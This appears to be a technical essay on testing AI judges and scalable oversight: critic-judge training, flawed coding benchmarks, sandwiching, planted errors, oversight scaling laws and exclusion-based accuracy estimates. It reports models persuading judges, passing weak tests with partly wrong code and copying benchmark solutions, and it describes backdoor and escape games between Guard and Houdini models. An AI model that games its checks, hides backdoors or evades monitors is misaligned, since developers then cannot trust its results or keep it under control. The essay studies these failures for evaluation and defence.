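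The solver can improve under a failing judge because training scores each attempt against the average for the same problem. Suppose 75% of the attempts are right, and the judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average approval rate is 75%, so right answers score 15 points above average and wrong ones 45 points below. Then suppose the critic grows so harsh that the judge approves only 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls from 85% to 32%, but right answers still score 2 points above average and wrong ones 6 points below, so training still favors right answers, though with a weaker signal.

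False rejections are less dangerous than false approvals as long as they affect right and wrong answers equally. They become harmful if the critic is better at attacking right answers than wrong ones, perhaps because the right answers are longer or less familiar.

The critic may not need training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each question and favoured those that a weaker judge scored highest. On 10 programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an untrained critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and selecting its most effective critiques gave no measurable further benefit.

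Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on every question, while selecting among existing answers to a question can't. Kenton and colleagues found that success at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. An untrained critic may catch ordinary mistakes but miss tricks that the solver develops during training. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training runs.

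### Program tests make mistakes too

Confident prose doesn't affect the result of a program test, but the test can still reward the wrong work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used benchmark of real software repairs. Reviewers examined 138 problems that models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over implementation details. In 18.8%, tests checked for features that the problem description didn't specify. The 138 problems make up about 28% of the full set, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty.

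OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew its support after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the figure at 15% to 24%, based on a separate audit of the whole set. Some of the benchmark's tests required the exact class names the original programmers had used.

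In training, a test like that gives no reward to a correct program with a different class name. The learner can earn the reward only by guessing the name or remembering it from the published code. Tests that are too easy, by contrast, reward incorrect programs. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because their raters typically tried only two or three simple tests. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed.

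A model can also pass a sound test without solving the problem itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

These audits cover evaluation benchmarks, so they don't measure the error rate in laboratories' private training tests. But if widely used public benchmarks contain this many faults, developers should audit a sample of their training tests before treating them as ground truth. The audit should include solutions that passed as well as ones that failed, because bad work that was rewarded can be found only among the solutions that passed.

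### Training repeatedly on model output

Some developers train a model on its own answers, or on those of an earlier version, and repeat the process. This can degrade the model even without a faulty judge, because each round copies a limited sample. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs use an unusual method. The developer samples 100 proofs, trains the next model to reproduce their proportions, and repeats. The method's share drifts up or down by chance, and if one sample contains no examples of it, no later model will use it.

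If p is the share of proofs that use the method, p(1 − p) measures how varied the proofs are. With n samples per round, each round multiplies this variety by 1 − 1/n on average. After 100 rounds, about 37% remains with 100 samples per round, and about 99% with 10,000. Fresh data from the original source also limits the loss. If 10 of the 100 proofs in each round come from that source, the average variety levels off at about 95% of its starting value. Real models don't copy proportions exactly, and one that favours its most likely answers will lose variety faster.

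Filtering the answers between rounds can improve the model or make it worse. If the filter keeps a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. A filter that keeps 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones doubles the odds each round, so accuracy reaches 97% after three rounds. But if the same filter keeps 45% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones on one type of question, accuracy on that type falls to 33% over the same three rounds, even though the average across all questions may still rise.

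Even a good filter may stop helping after a few rounds, as it did in the self-training experiments by Song and colleagues. Further rounds then need new information, such as harder questions, original data or an outside test.

### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while gold accuracy falls | The learner has found outputs that the signals wrongly favour | Return to the checkpoint with the best gold accuracy, read the highest-scoring wrong answers, and add a signal that rejects them before resuming |
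| Outputs get longer but no more accurate | The judge or reward model favours length | Compare the scores of long and short answers of equal quality, and limit the length of critiques |
| The judge approves more wrong answers | The solver has learned to persuade it | Add a critic, retrieved evidence or a stronger judge |
| The judge rejects more right answers | The critic has learned to persuade it | Shorten the critiques or allow a rebuttal, and stop if right answers no longer score higher than wrong ones |
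| Answers become more alike | Repeated training has removed rare answers | Mix in original data and take larger samples |

The gold labels for these checks must cover outputs from the current model, because older outputs may not contain the new exploit. There must also be enough labels to show a decline in accuracy. With 400 fresh answers at each checkpoint and an accuracy of about 75%, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 3,600 answers per checkpoint, or somewhat fewer if the developer reuses the same questions.

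Some warning signs are very easy to monitor. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's written explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial. A developer could track that length at every training step and collect gold labels when it starts to fall.

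## Testing whether a model has passed human-level judgement

Tracking gold accuracy during training shows whether a learner is getting worse. It is harder to show that the learner has become better than people, because people usually supply the reference answers, and a learner that corrects a mistake in those answers is marked wrong.

Suppose raters label 100 yes-or-no items and get 80 right. One model mostly copies them, and another corrects many of their mistakes.

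| | Items | Copying model right | Correcting model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label right | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Human label wrong | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| True accuracy | | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement with human labels | | 96% | 82% |

Only 80 of the 100 labels are right, so a perfect model would score 80%, and a model that scores 96% must repeat at least 16 of the raters' 20 errors. The copying model scores 96% by matching 78 right labels and 18 wrong ones, which puts it 14 points above the better model. A fair test needs a better reference than these labels.

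### Sandwiching

People who know more than the model can provide better references. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model with the help of an oversight method, and experts score the result. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the two groups. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the method's effect shows in the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

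In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or unaided people.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got a less encouraging result with 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards (95% interval 68% to 74%). The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both options made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not measurably improve their overall accuracy.

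In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching GPT-4's answers online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier data and found that, on the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 40%. If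 they defer to the model instead of guessing, they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% without checking any of its claims, which is better than either would score alone. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can. This strategy doesn't explain the gain on Bowman and colleagues' other task, which involved questions about long texts.

A successful sandwiching experiment shows that a method helps non-experts get closer to expert verdicts on questions that experts can answer. The experiment should always include the model alone as a baseline, because otherwise non-experts who merely defer to the model can appear to be overseeing it.

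The method also stops working when experts are no longer better than the model. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models and a clinician could tell correct solutions to medical questions from flawed ones. The best model had an F1 score of 0.94 and the clinician 0.55. Approving all 222 solutions would have scored 0.44. Several clinicians had supplied the gold labels, so a panel might still have matched the model, but a single clinician could not have served as the expert.

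### Planted errors

A developer can also create a reference by deliberately inserting a flaw into an answer. Even if nobody knows whether the original was right, the altered version is almost certainly worse, so the two form a pair with a known order. Jan Leike describes this idea in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he worked on at OpenAI. He calls such alterations "tampers" and proposes training models to insert flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

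The test measures how often a judge or critic catches the kinds of flaws people thought to insert. Leike warns that the choice of flaws matters a lot and that natural ones are hard to produce. CriticGPT, for instance, missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but it had trained on bugs of the same kind.

A judge can also reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* therefore scores whether a model names the flaw as well as whether it notices that something is wrong. Experts wrote the flaws in a set of solutions to difficult science questions, and the best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions (95% interval 62% to 76%). OpenAI's o3 model matched the experts on only 79% even when it was also given the correct solution, so some misses reflect disagreement over where an error begins. Another language model decided whether a model's description of the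 error matched the experts' description, which adds further errors.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. Scoring only the verdicts would have counted all these arguments as correct.

### Answers that arrive later

One way to test a model against people is to have both judge questions whose answers neither can see yet. Hidden program tests can then show whether code works, and next month's sales figures can show whether a forecast was right. Because these outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, the comparison can show that a model is more accurate than the best available experts.

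Elasky and colleagues used hidden program tests to measure a Qwen judge's error rate, which fell from 22% to 11% when the judge was given a single critique. The evidence for human judges is weaker. Leike describes an experiment in which people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They did better on average with a critic's help, but the uncertainty was large enough that the whole difference might have been noise. The same project had found a clear improvement on deliberately inserted bugs, but that result did not show whether people judged real programs more accurately.

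Outcome tests can mislead when outcomes are available for only some cases. Doctors order biopsies mainly for suspicious scans, so a test based on biopsies contains few of the cancers that both the doctor and the model missed. Outcome tests can also mislead if the answers were in the model's training data, or if the outcome is a poor measure, like the faulty software tests in the previous section. Sometimes waiting for the outcome is unacceptable, as in Leike's example of finding out whether an AI agent's actions harmed a person.

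### Reviewing only the disagreements

Expert time is expensive, but a developer can save much of it by sending experts only the items on which the model and the raters disagree. In the opening example, the correcting model disagrees with the human labels on 18 of the 100 items. Experts would find that the model is right on 14 of them and the raters on 4, so the model is 10 percentage points more accurate. This figure is exact if the experts are right, because the model and the raters are either both right or both wrong on the items where they agree.

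However, the review doesn't measure either side's accuracy, because the experts never see the six mistakes that the model and the raters share. If the developer counted every agreement as correct, the model would appear to be 96% accurate instead of 90%, and the raters 86% instead of 80%.

In the data from Shi and colleagues, experts could have found Sonnet's 2.8-point lead over people by judging only the items on which Sonnet and the people gave different answers. These were the 28% of items that one side got right and the other got wrong, plus any that both got wrong in different ways.

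The experts should see both answers in random order, without knowing which came from the model. They should also decide before reading any critique, so that a persuasive one can't sway them.

### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

An easy-to-hard test starts with cases that ordinary raters can label reliably, such as contracts of up to ten pages. The developer trains the model only on these, then tests it on 100-page contracts that a team of experts has checked. If the model judges the long contracts more accurately than the raters do, what it learned generalizes beyond the cases they could label reliably.

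The model that Tao and colleagues trained with HERO is a rough example. It trained only on easy-to-verify problems and averaged 66.3% on hard-to-verify ones. But an answer that is hard to verify may still be easy to find, and the experiment didn't compare the model with human raters.

The hard cases in such a test must still be easy enough for someone to supply gold labels, so success on 100 pages is only indirect evidence of success on 3,000. Testing at several lengths helps, because a steady decline in performance between 10, 30 and 100 pages would be a warning, although performance that stays level over that range could still drop at greater lengths. The model may also have seen hard cases before the developer's training began, in which case the test measures recall of that earlier training.

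### Scaling laws for oversight

Model strength can be varied in the same way as difficulty. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

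1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines showing how each role's rating in a game rises with a model's general ability, taken from a public chatbot ranking. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if Houdini were 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
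|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses would succeed 50% of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

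The estimates allow for oversight in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 51% chance overall. Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the highest overall chance.

These figures are extrapolations from fitted lines, and no people played the Guard. The models were told to act as adversaries and may not behave like a model that has learned to deceive. The slopes can also mislead, because stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly by writing more backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to spot.

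The approach is still useful for testing a judge. Measuring oversight at several gaps in ability between the judge and the model it oversees can show whether the judge becomes less reliable as the gap grows, which a single pair of models cannot show.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these tests need someone or something that can determine the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) relaxes that requirement by showing how to estimate a model's accuracy from experts' judgements that particular answers are wrong. For example, a cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but may be able to say that it isn't a heart disease.

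Suppose every question has K options and each option has its own specialist. For each question, the developer asks one randomly chosen specialist whether their option is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

Now compare the model's answers with the excluded options. A right answer never matches the excluded option. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), since there are K − 1 wrong options. If the model's accuracy is A, the share of answers that hit the excluded option is therefore

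h = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1)h.

With four options and a 10% share of hits, A = 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. The model avoided the excluded option 90% of the time, but 90% would greatly overstate its accuracy because two-thirds of its wrong answers also avoid that option.

Exclusions contain less information than ordinary labels. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, a developer needs

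n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

exclusions. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is 386 exclusions for every 100 ordinary labels. With 16 options and 22% accuracy, roughly the situation in one of Yin and colleagues' tests on financial reports, it is about 6,500.

### Combining exclusions with ordinary labels

The procedure produces both ordinary labels and exclusions, so the developer can estimate accuracy from each and average the two, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. Suppose 1,000 four-option questions produce 250 ordinary labels and 750 exclusions. The model answers 180 of the 250 correctly, an accuracy of 72%. It picks the excluded option on 78 of the 750, or 10.4%, which gives an estimated accuracy of 68.8% (1 − 3 × 0.104).

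The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances of the two estimates. For a model that is about 70% accurate, the weights are 0.56 for the ordinary labels and 0.44 for the exclusions. The combined estimate is 70.6%, with a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points, compared with ±5.7 for the ordinary labels alone. Yin and colleagues also derive a maximum-likelihood version, which gave almost the same results.

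Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing multiple-choice benchmarks. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the combined estimate for a small version of GPT-5 was 78.0%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. On a smaller set of difficult science questions, the estimate was 65.1%, compared with 59.5% using the full key. They generated the exclusions from the answer keys, without specialists, so the experiments check the statistics but not whether specialists can make reliable exclusions.

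### When the exclusions are wrong

The formula assumes that the excluded option is chosen at random from the wrong ones. If specialists could choose what to exclude, they would tend to pick obviously wrong options, which the model also avoids. The share of hits might then fall from 10% to 2%, and the formula would give 94% accuracy for a model that is right 70% of the time.

The estimate also assumes that specialists never exclude the right answer. Suppose each specialist wrongly rejects their own option 10% of the time when it is correct. With four options, about 3% of the excluded options are then correct. The estimate for the 70% model falls to 64%, and a perfect model would appear to be only 90% accurate. As in the opening table, a model loses credit for correcting a specialist.

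Both kinds of label must also come from the same mix of questions, and the questions must have a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended tasks can fit this format. For example, each engineer on a project could say whether a fault comes from their own component.

A model that scores well may have surpassed every individual specialist. But even when the method's assumptions hold, the test can't show that the model has surpassed the specialists working together, because asking all K of them about every question would reveal the answer by elimination.

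### Using exclusions to design agents

Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to improve an AI system. Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, assemble workflows in which a language model reviews a question, drafts answers and combines them. The programs normally keep the workflows with the highest accuracy on a validation set, but Yin and colleagues used scores based on exclusions instead. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts.

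The size of the gain is uncertain because Yin and colleagues ran each search with two scores, the share of exclusions avoided and the corrected accuracy, and reported the better result. With ADAS, using the share of exclusions avoided led to 47.2% on the science questions, while using corrected accuracy led to 42.4%. On medical abstracts, corrected accuracy gave the better result, 67.8% compared with 61.6%.

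They attribute the gaps to the correction, which multiplies the noise by K − 1. But the correction multiplies the differences between workflows by the same factor, so both scores rank every workflow identically on the same validation questions. The gaps may arise because the programs respond to the size of a score as well as the ranking, or they may come from chance in the search. Repeated runs would help separate these explanations, and a search guided by the full answer key would show how much worse the search does with the weaker signal.

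### A minimum protocol

1. **Write down the claim before testing.** Specify which people the model should beat, how many of them vote, how long they have and what tools they can use. This prevents a later switch between the three meanings of "human level".
2. **Hide a gold set from training.** Use it for nothing else, including choosing weights, thresholds or stopping points. Its labels should come from outcomes or experts, and never from the extra signal under test.
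3. **Measure the people again.** Score single raters and a pooled vote on the same items and in the same period as the model. Jain and colleagues reran their human baseline because performance may vary with the time of day or week.
4. **Train comparison students.** Train one on the pooled human labels, one on the extra signal alone and one on the mixture, with the same starting model and amount of training. Score the mixed labels themselves too.
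5. **Report an interval for each difference.** Suppose that on 500 items, the model alone is right on 70 and the pooled vote alone on 45. The model leads by 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 9.2. If several items come from one document, resample whole documents when calculating the interval, because their errors are related.
6. **Test the weak spots separately.** Include planted errors, the hardest cases and the items on which raters share a misconception, since a good average can hide failure on all of them.
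7. **Match the wording to the comparison.** An unqualified "better than human" fits none of the results below.

| What the model beats | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|
| The average single rater | It is more accurate than a typical rater from this pool on these tasks |
| A pooled vote of five raters | It is more accurate than a vote of five such raters |
| A student trained on the extra signal alone | Adding human labels to the signal improved training |
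| The mixed labels it trained on | It is more accurate than its own supervision |
| Experts, on answers revealed later | It is more accurate than these experts on this kind of question, with the time and tools they had |
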